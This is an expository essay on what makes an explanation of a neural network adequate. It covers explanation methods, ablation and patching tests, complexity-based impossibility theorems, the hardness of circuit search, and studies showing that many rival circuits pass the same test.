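# What counts as an adequate explanation of a neural network, and whether the answer depends on mathematics or on agreement

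## What it means to explain a neural network and to judge the explanation adequate

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a stretch of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetical steps. Its weights, or parameters, are numbers that a training procedure adjusts over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. In ordinary use, the weights then stay the same from one input to the next. The network's activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input on the way to an output. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that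 developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read every weight and activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but that access is still far from an explanation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model by present standards, has about eight billion weights. A person doing one multiplication a second would need roughly 250 years to work out the next word fragment, and would then know only what the network's output already showed. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. Such a network is not simulatable. Lipton added that a very long list of rules or a very deep decision tree isn't either, so the problem is size and is not specific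 to neural networks.

An explanation of a network is a simpler account, in words, formulas or diagrams, of why or how the network produces a stated behaviour. The philosophers Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher resist this usage in *What is Interpretability?* (2020). They hold that networks are already explainable, because added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but doesn't stop it from being one. In their view, people instead lack interpretation, the step from one explanation to a more understandable one. The disagreement is partly about words, since their "interpretation" is close to what most machine-learning researchers mean by "explanation".

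### The main kinds of explanation

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant based on the output of a neural network whose inputs are debt ratio, number of late payments and average age of accounts. A feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its part in that one output, perhaps −0.30 for the debt ratio, −0.15 for the late payments and +0.05 for the age of the accounts. The counterpart for images is a saliency map, which marks the pixels where a small change would most alter the output.

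The lender could also build a smaller model that imitates the network. A well-known method, LIME, fits a short linear formula to the network's behaviour near one input. For this applicant, the formula might amount to "each extra point of debt ratio lowers the score by two", and it would hold only for people much like her. Someone has to choose how similar those people must be, and that choice can change the formula. In the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton asked who could say which settings were correct when nobody had rigorously defined the objective.

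Neither of these methods requires looking inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability does, because it explains a network by its internal parts and their causal roles. Much of this research looks for circuits, which are subsets of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carry out particular behaviours. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through a small, well-studied example that Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. A transformer, the design behind current language models, reads the sequence A B C A B and should continue with C. It has components called attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. One of these, the previous-token head, copies information about each token (a word or word fragment) to the next position, so the position of C also carries information about the B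 before it. At the final B, a later head called the induction head finds the position with the matching information and raises the probability of the token there, which is C. These two kinds of head are enough to produce the behaviour in a two-layer network without other machinery. Larger models do something similar with more parts.

Attention heads make convenient units for a diagram, but single neurons often do not, because one neuron may respond strongly to several things that seem unrelated to a human reader. This is the reason for sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites internal activity as a sum of a few learned features. If *h* stands for the activations at one place in the network, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

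h ≈ Dz,

where the columns of *D* form a large dictionary of directions and *z* lists how strongly each direction is present, with nearly all entries at zero. In the standard form, training makes the quantity ‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁ small. The squared error penalises a poor reconstruction, the sum of absolute strengths discourages the use of many directions at once, and λ sets the balance between them. The result is still only a list of vectors. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and gives it a label, say "explosives", and the explanation of a chatbot's refusal might then be that the "explosives" feature was active and pushed the output towards refusing. The label is a hypothesis about the feature, and a coherent label does not guarantee that the network uses the feature in the way the label suggests.

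### Testing a claim about the inside

Researchers test such claims mostly by interfering with the network. Ablation removes a part, or replaces its activity with zero or an average value, to see what changes. Activation patching copies a part's activity from one run of the network into another. Both compare a score before and after the change:

effect of S on input x = M(f(x)) − M(f(x with the activity of S replaced)),

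where *f* is the network, *S* the part in question and *M* some measure of the behaviour, such as the lead of the right answer over a wrong one. In the example above, a researcher could store the induction head's activity at the last position of A B C A B and insert it into a run on A B D A B. If the account is right, the prediction should swing from D towards C. If the researcher ablates the previous-token head instead, the induction head loses the trace it depends on and the prediction of C should weaken.

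These experiments can show that a circuit is necessary, sufficient or both. It is necessary if removing it impairs the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher replaces the activity of everything outside it. Barez and colleagues report that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that it typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behaviour. A measurable effect also leaves doubt about which pathway produced it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in the field, notes that the effect of a patch can flow through dormant or parallel pathways.

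### The five parts of an adequacy standard

Ablation cannot show whether 70% of a behaviour is enough. Deciding that requires an adequacy standard, a rule for when an explanation is good enough. The standard has five parts: the behaviour explained, the audience, the purpose, the test and the threshold. The table gives illustrative entries for the lender and for a laboratory that claims to have found a mechanism. It does not cover what the law requires of lenders.

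| Part | Lender explaining a refusal | Laboratory claiming a mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour explained | One refusal of one applicant | An ability across a whole class of inputs |
| Audience | The applicant | Other researchers |
| Purpose | To correct a mistake, contest the decision or apply again | To establish how the network computes its output |
| Test | Change the named factors and run the network again | Ablate and patch the named parts, on fresh inputs and against random parts of equal number |
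| Threshold | The refusal turns into an approval | The circuit alone keeps, say, 80% of the performance |

Suppose we judge one explanation, "your debt ratio was too high and you had three late payments", by both columns. The lender lowers the debt ratio in the file, deletes the late payments, reruns the network and gets an approval, so the explanation passes the lender's test. It fails the laboratory's, even if it is true, because it names no internal part of the network and covers only one case. The reverse happens with a circuit of forty units that keeps 95% of the network's performance on loan decisions. Researchers might accept it, but the applicant would find nothing in it to correct or dispute.

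Purposes can conflict even when explaining a single credit refusal. Lipton observed that applicants can improve their debt ratio by regularly asking for higher credit limits while spending the same amount, which doesn't make them better able to repay. An explanation that tells an applicant exactly what to change helps her, but may make the score less reliable for the lender.

Standards also differ among people inside a laboratory. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. The criteria are evidence of necessity and sufficiency, a small circuit, results on held-out data, causal interventions, comparison with null baselines, and stability when the random starting point or the order of pruning changes. The paper uses an automated auditing tool to apply the checklist to a toy explanation of how a language model picks the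 right name in sentences such as "Sara and Tom came in, and Tom handed the keys to". The explanation met most of the criteria but failed on stability, because nobody had repeated the search from several starting points or checked what happened when two candidate parts tied for removal. Given the same experimental results, a reader who requires only causal evidence would accept this circuit, but one who also requires stability would not.

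### Lipton's complaint, ten years on

The lack of a shared rule is an old complaint. When Lipton surveyed the literature in 2016, he found that papers called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and that the motives they gave were "diverse and occasionally discordant". He sorted these motives into trust, the discovery of causes, transfer to new conditions, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness. They call for different kinds of explanation. If trust only means confidence that a model performs well, a sufficiently accurate model is already trustworthy and an explanation adds nothing. For transfer, accuracy on existing data is not enough. Lipton's example, from work by Caruana and colleagues, is a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated such patients more aggressively,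 but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have taken that treatment away.

Lipton found a similar split over what makes a model interpretable. Some researchers wanted transparency, an understanding of how the model works, while others accepted an explanation given after the fact. People's explanations of their own decisions meet only the second standard, since nobody can inspect the process in their brains. He concluded that "interpretability" covered several ideas, and in the magazine version of his paper he asked that any claim about it specify a definition.

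Methods have changed a great deal since then, but the situation has changed less. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted metrics for the faithfulness, completeness or usefulness of interpretations as one of the field's problems. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) grades four common families of methods, including sparse autoencoders, on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and finds that none meets all three criteria. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework with formulas for each dimension of quality, but concede that its thresholds may lack theoretical grounding. The fifth part of the standard is therefore still missing, even where researchers have written down a test.

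### Three diagnoses and four rival standards

On one view, the obstacle to an adequate explanation is mathematical. Several impossibility theorems show that no explanation can have certain desirable properties all at once, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether a network's behaviour has a unique mechanistic explanation. Where such a theorem applies, people can only decide which property to give up.

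Another diagnosis is that researchers, auditors and regulators have never agreed on what an explanation must deliver, to whom and to what degree. Lipton's survey fits this diagnosis. The remedy would be a community standard, which is a standard of adequacy that a group accepts and applies to its members' work.

The remaining diagnosis is that knowledge of neural networks is immature. Sharkey and colleagues argue that neurons, attention heads and layers all fail as natural units, and that current methods for finding better ones lack solid theoretical foundations. If nobody yet knows the right parts, a rule about how to describe them is premature. Careful studies of tiny networks that learn group operations (rules for combining mathematical objects, such as doing one reshuffling of a set and then another) give this diagnosis some support. As Barez and colleagues recount, Chughtai and colleagues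 published an account of the learned algorithm in 2023, Stander and colleagues called it incomplete in 2024 and proposed a different one, and Wu and colleagues found both incomplete in 2025 and proposed a broader account that covered them.

Each diagnosis can be true of some disputes, and we can sort the disputes by what resolves them. If two people stop disagreeing about an explanation once they settle on the same five parts, their dispute was about standards. If they stop only after one of them learns more about the network, the cause was ignorance. If they still disagree after both steps because no explanation could meet the standard they share, that suggests the cause is mathematical.

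Whether an explanation counts as adequate depends largely on which of four rival standards it is tested against. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes, rather than what merely seems plausible. Completeness is how much it includes of what matters to the behaviour explained. Predictive use is how well it helps someone predict, change or correct the network's behaviour. Auditability is how well someone other than its author can check and contest it.

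*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats faithfulness as the one non-negotiable requirement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that faithfulness is well defined because networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. Sharkey and colleagues instead define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

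## What the impossibility theorems rule out

If the obstacle to an adequate explanation is mathematical, neither agreement nor more research will remove it. Two recent papers argue for such a limit using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The string "01" repeated a million times is two million characters long, but one line of code prints it, so its complexity is low. A program that prints a record of two million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record. This is because there are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs of under *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself.

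The choice of programming language changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, the length of a translator between the two languages. More seriously, no general procedure can compute the complexity. If one existed, a program much shorter than a million bits could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits, but by definition no program that short can print that string. The conditional form, C(y|x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs *y* given *x*.

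### The quadrilemma

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that four conditions cannot all hold at once: an AI system works in an environment where the right outputs are complex, it performs well there, its explanation is short enough for a person to read, and the explanation is completely faithful. They call this a quadrilemma.

Each condition needs a measure. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the system gives to output *y* for input *x*. The measure of performance is the log loss, −log Q(y|x), which is small when the system gave the right output a high probability. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/1,024 gives a loss of ten bits. The complexity of the environment is the average of C(y|x) over the inputs and right outputs that occur in it. An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program, the interpreter, can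 compute the system's output probabilities from it to any desired precision.

Interpretability is the hardest of the four to define, and Suzuki and Wang avoid defining it. They rely only on the fact that people cannot take in a very long text, which makes shortness necessary but not sufficient for interpretability. The published weights of an open model are completely faithful, since anyone can run them, but they are far too long. At the reading speed Suzuki and Wang assume, seven billion eight-bit weights would take about 14 years to read without stopping.

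For every input *x*, output *y* and completely faithful explanation *e* of the system's behaviour on that input, they prove that

−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c.

Here |e| is the number of characters in the explanation, *L* is the maximum number of bits per character, and *c* is a constant that is the same for every system, input and output.

The proof treats the explanation as part of a compressed file. Suppose the sender and the receiver both have *x* and *e*, and the sender wants to transmit *y*. The interpreter uses *e* to compute the probability of each possible output. The sender lays the outputs side by side on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a segment as long as its probability. To identify *y*, the sender gives a binary fraction that falls inside its segment, which takes a few more than −log Q(y|x) digits. The receiver draws the same line and reads off *y*. The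 interpreter, the decoder, the explanation and the fraction therefore form a program that produces *y* from *x*, and by definition no such program can be shorter than C(y|x). The logarithmic term covers the extra digits needed to mark where one part of the program ends and the next begins.

Suppose C(y|x) is 1,000 bits, the log loss is 100 bits, and each character takes 7 bits. If we ignore the constant, the explanation and its logarithmic term must total at least 900 bits. An explanation of 126 characters is long enough, since 882 + 19.6 = 901.6 bits, but one of 125 characters is slightly too short. If the system were worse, with a log loss of 600 bits, 55 characters would be enough.

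This result's main strength is its generality. Earlier theorems covered particular methods, such as feature attribution in Bilodeau and colleagues' 2024 result, but Suzuki and Wang's covers any text from which a program can recover the system's behaviour. They conclude that in most applications people should give up complete faithfulness, because the environment can't be simplified and a poor system or an unreadable explanation would be unacceptable.

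### How much the inequality requires in practice

An explanation of 126 characters is one readable sentence. The inequality implies an unreadable explanation only if C(y|x) is enormous, but C(y|x) can never exceed the length of *y* by more than a constant, because a program can always contain *y* and print it. For a single input, then, the inequality cannot require an explanation much longer than the output. A yes-or-no loan decision is one bit long, so the bound implies almost nothing about it. For a chatbot's reply of 300 characters, the bound is at most about 300 characters, and someone who can read the reply can read an explanation of that length. The shortest completely faithful explanation may be much longer, but this theorem does not establish that. The theorem has more force for image generators, whose outputs run to millions of bits.

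It is also stronger when one explanation must cover many inputs. Suzuki and Wang note only that an explanation of the whole system must be at least about as long as the explanation of any single input, but their coding argument also applies to a batch. Let *x* be the files of a million applicants and *y* the million correct decisions, and suppose no program much shorter than a million bits can produce the decisions from the files. If the network gives each correct decision a probability of 0.9, its total log loss is about 152,000 bits. A completely faithful explanation then needs about 848,000 bits, which is 121,000 characters, or about 20,000 words.

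The weak point is the assumption that no short program exists. If the decisions follow no pattern, a network can get them right only by memorising them. If they follow a rule that the network has learned, that rule is itself a short program and the requirement shrinks. Randomness doesn't increase the requirement either. When repayment depends on events that nobody could foresee, the complexity of the outcomes and the network's log loss rise by about the same amount and cancel. The requirement is then roughly the information about correct outputs that the network has stored and that nobody could write down more briefly.

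Suzuki and Wang's Proposition 7 shows that this remainder need not be zero. They imagine an environment where the only right output is a long string without any pattern. Because the output is not random, a system that always prints the string has a log loss of zero. Yet the complexity can be as high as one likes, and a completely faithful explanation has to contain the string. This proves that the inequality has content, but the system in the example has only memorised a string. Suzuki and Wang hypothesise that ordinary language is similar, because nobody produced good text by machine before large language models, but they accept that no calculation can confirm the hypothesis.

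The constant *c* also matters, because it is negative and includes three times the length of the interpreter. An interpreter of 300 bits, about 40 characters of code, would cancel the 900 bits in the worked example. A tighter version of the proof's last step would count the interpreter only once, but any program that turned English sentences into output probabilities would be far longer than 300 bits. In the extreme case, the interpreter could contain the network. The explanation "run it" would then be completely faithful, and the inequality would still hold because *c* would be a very large negative number. For a human audience, the interpreter corresponds to what the reader already knows, so even within the theorem, how short an explanation can be depends on who receives it.

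Suzuki and Wang note in Remark 3 that their result also covers the inside of the network, which mechanistic interpretability studies, because one can attach the internal activations to the output and apply the result unchanged. This also removes the loophole for loan decisions, because *y* then consists of one bit plus thousands of activations. But an explanation then counts as completely faithful only if it reproduces every activation to any precision, and the previous section's account of the induction head leaves those numbers out.

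Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that they treat only complete faithfulness, and they leave the measurement of partial faithfulness to later work. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an explanation that gives every probability correctly to three decimal places. We can extend it a little by treating a short explanation as a small model, since the inequality applies to that model too. In the worked example, a 50-character explanation supplies about 367 bits, so anyone who used it alone to predict the right output would have a log loss of at least 633 bits, compared with 100 for the network. This limits how well short texts can predict entire outputs, but a short text could still predict one aspect of the output very well, such as whether a chatbot will refuse a request.

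### The complexity gap

Rao (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler argument in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. He models an AI system as a function *f* from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function *g* that approximates it. K(g) is the length of the shortest program that computes *g*, and *g* counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most some number *k*. The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, *f* and *g* give different outputs on at least one input. If *g* agreed with *f* everywhere, the short program for *g* would also compute *f*, which contradicts the assumption that *f* has no program that short.

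The theorem guarantees only that a simpler explanation will disagree with the network on at least one input. A network might refuse an applicant exactly when the debt ratio exceeds 40%, with one exception among a million possible files. The rule "refuse above 40%" is simpler than the network's function and matches it in 999,999 cases. Adding the exception makes the rule exact and takes only about 20 more bits, enough to identify one file in a million.

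Whether that rule is a good explanation depends on how we measure error. Rao uses both the expected error, an average over the inputs that occur in practice, and the worst-case error, the largest disagreement on any input. If a wrong decision counts as 1 and all files are equally likely, the rule has an expected error of one in a million and a worst-case error of 1. A lender checking its overall lending policy would accept the rule, so the complexity gap theorem is almost irrelevant to the lender. The theorem is a serious obstacle for an auditor looking for a hidden exception, who would not accept a rule that leaves the exception out.

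K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function as the network, not the size of the network itself. A network with a billion weights that has learned to add two numbers computes the same function as a few lines of code, so it has a short and exact explanation. Since K(f) is uncomputable, no general procedure can determine whether a particular trained network has such an explanation.

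Rao also claims a much larger error for random functions. Suppose the input is a list of *n* yes-or-no features and a coin toss has fixed each of the 2ⁿ possible outputs. According to his theorem, for almost any such function, every explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs errs on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong, because an explanation that stores 70% of the table and guesses "no" for the rest is much shorter than the table and errs on only about 15%. His argument does work for explanations below about 18% of the table's length. With 20 features, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and no explanation under about 189,000 bits gets more than three-quarters of them right. This limit is substantial, but it applies to functions without any pattern, and a network that performs well on new cases has not learned such a function.

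### Why a local explanation can be simpler

An applicant who asks why the lender refused her needs an explanation of only that decision. Rao's comparison of local and global explanations shows how much smaller such an explanation can be. He considers functions whose output changes at a rate of at most *L* as the input changes, and allows an explanation an error of at most δ. One way to build a global explanation is to divide the input space into small cubes and list one output value for each. With *d* features, each running from 0 to 1, this takes about (L√d / 2δ)ᵈ cubes. If *L* is 2 and δ is 0.1, three features need 5,832 cubes, and ten features need about a million billion.

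One number may be enough to explain the same function near a single applicant. Within a distance of δ/L, here 0.05, the output can't change by more than 0.1, so the applicant's own output is accurate enough for everyone in that neighbourhood. Rao claims that the length of a local explanation grows only with the logarithm of Lr/δ for a neighbourhood of any radius *r*. But his proof doesn't count the space needed to store the output values when a neighbourhood needs more than one. There are roughly (Lr/δ)ᵈ of them, which is about a million for ten features and a radius of 0.2. That is still far fewer than the whole function needs, mostly because the neighbourhood is small.

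The global figures also apply to only one way of building an explanation, and another way may give a shorter one. The lower bound that Rao states for every function of this kind cannot be right, because a constant function satisfies the condition and a single number explains it exactly. Only the more irregular functions in the class need long explanations.

Such theorems don't address whether an explanation is useful to the applicant, as the single-number explanation shows. "Applicants very similar to you score about 0.3" is short and accurate throughout its neighbourhood, so it fully meets Rao's definition, which requires only a simple function close to the original. But it doesn't mention the debt ratio or the late payments, so it gives the applicant nothing to correct or contest.

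### Circuits that are hard to find

A short and accurate explanation may exist but take too long to find. A network with 300 parts has 2³⁰⁰ subsets of parts, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can test them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) ask whether a cleverer search could avoid this. They point out that researchers use rules of thumb to find circuits without understanding how hard the underlying problems are. Some of their proofs start from problems that computer scientists already believe to be intractable, such as CLIQUE, the problem of finding a given number of points in a graph that are all connected to one another. They translate CLIQUE into a question about circuits, so that a fast method for the circuit question would also solve CLIQUE quickly.

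In neuroscience, *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) proves a related result about vital neurons, those whose deactivation eliminates a behaviour. Finding them is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. This result may not apply to artificial networks, because the proof relies on neural circuits that are already that hard to simulate, whereas running an ordinary artificial network on one input is routine.

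How hard the search is depends on what a researcher means by a minimal circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four grades of minimality. They illustrate them with a toy network of six parts and two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each 0 or 1. The network combines its parts by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The parts compute

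v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0,

where ⊕ stands for exclusive-or. The repeated parts cancel, so the network's output is simply *x*₂. A circuit counts as faithful here if it gives the same output for all four possible inputs.

| Grade of minimality | Condition on a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
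| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | v₁ |

Adolfi and colleagues devised a fast method for the weakest grade, which Hadad and colleagues restate and extend. A researcher puts the parts in some order and removes them from the front. Because the full network is faithful and the empty one is not, removing one more part must break the circuit at some point. The researcher can find such a point by repeatedly halving the range, so a network with a million parts needs only about 20 checks. Local minimality can take on the order of a million times a million checks, because the method has to retest the remaining parts until every one is essential. The drawback of the fast method is that a quasi-minimal circuit may contain nearly the whole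 network, as the five-part example does, and so explain very little.

Hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case. A rule of thumb may still work well on the networks that people train, but it is hard to know when it has worked. Hadad and colleagues address this with guarantees that cover a continuous range of inputs, whereas ordinary tests cover only the examples tried. For a circuit tested on a set of photographs, an input guarantee establishes that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every image within a chosen distance of those photographs. A patching guarantee establishes that the outputs stay this close when the researcher replaces the activity outside the circuit with any values it could take for inputs in a chosen region. The result therefore no longer depends on whether the researcher used zeros or an average.

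To prove an input guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network with a shared input. They then use a verifier, a program that searches for a mathematical proof that the two outputs can never differ by more than δ. In their experiments, tiny changes to the input made circuits found by ordinary sampling unfaithful, while their own circuits came with proofs. They worked with vision models that are standard in verification research. A language model with billions of weights is far larger, and each check requires a new proof, so the number of checks matters.

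### Does the lack of a perfect explanation rule out a criterion?

Each of these theorems needs a criterion of adequacy before it can be stated, so they can't show that no such criterion exists. Suzuki and Wang have to assume that an explanation is a text read by a fixed program, and that the probabilities recovered from it must be exact. Rao has to choose a limit on complexity and a measure of error. Hadad and colleagues write Φ(C, G) for "circuit *C* is faithful to network *G*" and let the user decide what faithful means, but they can't define a minimal faithful circuit until the user has done so. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), the circuit that researchers find depends on how they divide the network into parts, which variables they intervene on and how they measure faithfulness.

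People can judge imperfect explanations even if no perfect one exists. No finite decimal equals π, but a carpenter and an astronomer can each decide how many digits they need. Rao's framework works the same way. For any tolerated error δ, he defines κ(δ) as the lowest complexity that achieves it, and proves that this number always exists and never exceeds K(f). A criterion could then set a maximum length and a maximum error. The mathematics determines which combinations are achievable for a given network, but not which one a lender or a laboratory should require. Rao argues that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret and negligible error. To apply that result, someone must first decide how much error is negligible.

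In a more careful version of the argument, criteria exist but no explanation will meet any criterion worth having. Suppose researchers agreed that an explanation of a language model must fit on ten pages and predict 99% of its refusals, but no such explanation existed. Their standard would then be mathematically impossible to meet, and no further research on the network would help. This could well happen, but neither paper proves it for any trained network. Suzuki and Wang's theorem covers only exact explanations, and Rao's complexity gap depends on a quantity that nobody can compute and guarantees only one error.

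The mathematics does undermine one kind of criterion, the requirement that an explanation be the simplest possible. No general procedure can confirm that there is no shorter exact explanation. For circuits, the number of parts is finite and a complete search would settle the question, but the search is infeasible for any network of useful size. People can, however, apply a rule that asks for at most 200 words and at most 1% error on new cases, because they can count the words and test the cases.

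Suzuki and Wang advise explaining only those parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its application, so somebody has to decide which parts matter. The applicant may need only a short statement that holds for files close to her own. The auditor cares about rare exceptions anywhere, which a short explanation can omit while remaining accurate on average.

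## Why several explanations can pass the same test

Two explanations can contradict each other and still pass the same test equally well, even when the test is clear, achievable and easy to apply, such as a limit of 200 words and 1% error. This problem is called non-identifiability, a term from statistics. Suppose someone models a quantity as y = (a + b)x and finds that *y* is always five times *x*. Then a + b must be 5, but *a* could be 2 and *b* 3, or *a* could be 4 and *b* 1, and no further measurements of *x* and *y* will decide between them.

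Having several explanations is often harmless. "Your debt ratio was too high" and a circuit of forty units can both explain the same loan refusal because they answer different questions. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues call two explanations incompatible only if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but name different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

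### Forty-five thousand accounts of one small network

To see how often this happens, Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough to search completely. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes the exclusive-or (XOR) of two inputs, which is 1 only when the inputs differ. They searched for explanations in the two ways researchers use on larger networks.

The first strategy is to locate a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then work out what each part does. Méloux and colleagues listed every possible circuit, ran each one as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits by a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 descriptions that fitted the whole circuit, for a total of 45,543.

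The other strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for the neurons that carry it out. One algorithm for XOR computes "at least one input is 1" and "not both inputs are 1", then checks that both are true. To test whether a neuron represents the first statement, a researcher patches its activity from a run on the inputs 1 and 0 into a run on 0 and 0. The same swap in the algorithm changes its output from 0 to 1, so the network's output should change in the same way. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on this network. Both achieved perfect accuracy, and together they gave 159 different ways of matching an algorithm's steps to the network's neurons.

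As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. None of the networks had exactly one circuit description. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, at least up to four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause.

These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 descriptions of one circuit from another network that computes XOR. One neuron in its first hidden layer is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1. A logic gate has only two output values, so describing the neuron as a gate requires dividing this range somewhere. The neuron is described as "not both" if the dividing line is low and as "neither" if it is high. Both descriptions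 are accurate, and one that allowed three values would cover them.

Some of the other descriptions differ only in cases that never arise. In one, a neuron in the next layer computes "*P* or *Q*", where *P* is "not both" and *Q* is "neither". In another, the neuron just repeats *P*. These two differ only when *Q* is true and *P* is false, which can't happen because "neither" implies "not both".

| Inputs | P (not both) | Q (neither) | "P or Q" | "P" |
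|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One of each | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No input produces this | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The two descriptions agree on every input, so a test that uses only ordinary runs cannot distinguish them. A researcher could distinguish them by patching the missing combination into the network and observing the later neuron. Both descriptions pass because the criterion doesn't require this experiment, and adding it would remove this source of multiple explanations.

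Redundancy in the network is a separate reason several explanations can pass. In the same network, either of two neurons can play the role of "at least one input is 1" with a perfect score. The explanations conflict because each has to name a single place, and an account that mentioned both neurons would remove the conflict.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. They also tested one larger network, a classifier that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' behaviour. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least as many.

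### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues looked for the same problem in language models. They used five models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and the copying task that induction heads perform. They kept the task the same but varied the words across five sets of prompts. Four sets used words from different frequency bands, from rare to very common in the training data, and the fifth mixed them in their natural proportions. For each model and set, they ran an automated method called ACDC, which cuts every connection whose removal hardly changes the output. They ran it three times with fresh words, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

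The circuits differed, and the differences depended partly on word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency band shared 38.5% of the connections that either contained, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different bands. The gap was small but statistically reliable in every model. Someone who compared only the diagrams could conclude that the model has one mechanism for rare words and another for common ones.

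The transfer tests do not support that conclusion. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections that appeared under all five conditions and added those found in only one band. If the added connections were specialised, they should have helped mainly on their own band. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others. The gain on other bands was 81% of the gain on their own band in the smallest model and 97% in the largest. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only one to three points.

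A looser core, made up of the connections that appear under at least three of the five conditions, recovers at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. The strict core, which includes only the connections that appear under all five, keeps 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. A plausible reason for this drop is that larger models have more alternative routes, so each run of ACDC keeps a different selection of them. The connections shared by all the explanations may therefore be too few to explain the behaviour.

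Part of the variation comes from the method. Even when the frequency band stayed the same, only 21–27% of the largest model's connections appeared in all three runs. Yet across the five models, circuits from different runs did almost equally well on one another's test prompts, with accuracy ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

How researchers score a circuit can hide all this. The stricter method keeps only the connections that ACDC selected. The looser method, which Bayat Makou and colleagues say is standard in most of the field, keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. If an attention head has 100 outgoing connections and ACDC selected three, the looser method keeps all 100. For the strict core, the two scores differed by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and by 85 in the largest, where accuracy rose from about 12% under the stricter method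 to about 97% under the looser one. The looser method therefore lets more rival circuits pass. The next section discusses which method better measures faithfulness.

### Would the tests have noticed a real difference?

A failure to find specialised mechanisms proves little if the tests could not have found them. To check whether their tests could, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token indicated whether to copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads and the memorised table on other blocks. The circuits for the two rules shared only 21% of their connections, compared with 79% for repeated runs on the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The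 tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them.

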